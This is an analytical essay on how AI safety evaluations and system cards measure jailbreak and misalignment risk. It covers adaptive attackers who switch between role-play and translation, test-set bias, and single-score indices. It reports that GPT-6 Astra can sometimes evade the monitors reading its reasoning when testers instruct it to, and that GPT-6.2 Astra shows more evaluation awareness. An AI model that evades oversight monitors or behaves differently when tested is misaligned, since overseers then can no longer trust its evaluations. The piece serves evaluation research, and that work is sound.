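Last month, all 1,000 attacks used role-play. When the company replays them, it forecasts 50 successful attacks if it trains against role-play and 200 if it trains against both role-play and translation, so it trains against role-play. The attackers then switch to translation and succeed 400 times. The next month, the company replays the translation attacks and trains against translation, but the attackers switch back to role-play and again succeed 400 times instead of the forecast 50. Training against both would have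 halved the number of successful attacks every month, although it never looks best on the previous month's data.

A company can avoid this cycle by treating the situation as a leader-follower game. The company moves first by releasing a model, and the attackers follow by choosing the best attack against it. The company's problem is then

$$\min_\theta \max_{c\in S} r_\theta(c).$$

If the attackers know the model perfectly, they all use the worst context, and the average-case rate over attacks equals the worst-case value. Real attackers need time to find that context, so their attacks will probably fall somewhere between last month's and the worst possible.

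The number of attacks can also depend on the model. With 500 attacks on each model, A would have 1,050 failures and B only 460. But if the 90% success rate of attacks on B attracts 5,000 of them while A still gets 500, B would have 4,510 failures. A comparison that holds $m$ constant would then favor B, even though A would have fewer failures.

Publishing a test also changes the contexts, because developers can train on the test and attackers can learn from it which methods no longer work. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, but attackers still adapt. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions, iAfrica reports.

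A test set made from an old model's failures also favors a new model. Suppose each model fails on 5% of prompts, independently of the other. On a test set of only the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one 5% of the time, although they are equally good. A fairer comparison would run a new search for failures, of the same length, against each model.

### How system cards combine the evidence

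OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model released in September, contains both kinds of evidence. One set of tests uses difficult conversations chosen because earlier models had not handled them well, and OpenAI notes that the error rates don't represent average use. Another test uses a fixed set of jailbreaks from attacker models that had targeted earlier GPT models, so it has the bias against those models described above. OpenAI says it expects the earlier models to score lower for this reason. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. They test whether Astra resists unfamiliar attacks, but they don't remove the bias against the older models.

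Another test uses attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts, $n$, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$. A simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, is closer to an average-case measure. In this simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

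OpenAI's summary of a result can make it look more or less reassuring. On one set of prompt injection attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. But if each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks would succeed.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card, lists resistance to jailbreaks and better alignment as separate findings rather than combining the results into one number. It also includes a warning that Astra, when testers instruct it to, can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Ordinary tasks and adversarial tests thus gave different impressions of the same model, and OpenAI responded to both by releasing Astra and adding monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools. A few days later, OpenAI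 added to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The jailbreak tests in the card used the model without the classifiers and other safeguards in OpenAI's products. Their results therefore describe the model's own worst cases, and an attacker would find the product harder to break. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that every such claim should state the level at which testers collected the evidence. They give the example of two medical assistants built on the same model, one of which must ask about allergies and current medications before answering. Testers can't distinguish the two assistants by testing only the model.

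The evidence diverged again two months later in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but resisted jailbreaks less well. The alignment tests alone would not have revealed this decline. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so its similar scores are weaker evidence that it behaves similarly in use.

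Some organizations publish a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with an adversarial one to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A single number is convenient for a buyer comparing many models, but any such index must set how much an adversarial failure counts relative to an ordinary one. Model A ranks above model B on the simple average of the ordinary and worst-case failure rates (5% for A and 45% for B), but below it on the geometric mean (0.32% for A and 0.09% for B). Neither formula accounts for how many attacks a particular buyer expects.

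Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend publishing a profile of several results instead of one score. Buyers could apply their own estimates of $m$ and $s$ to separate failure rates, but developers rarely publish enough detail for this. In a preliminary review of nine documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.
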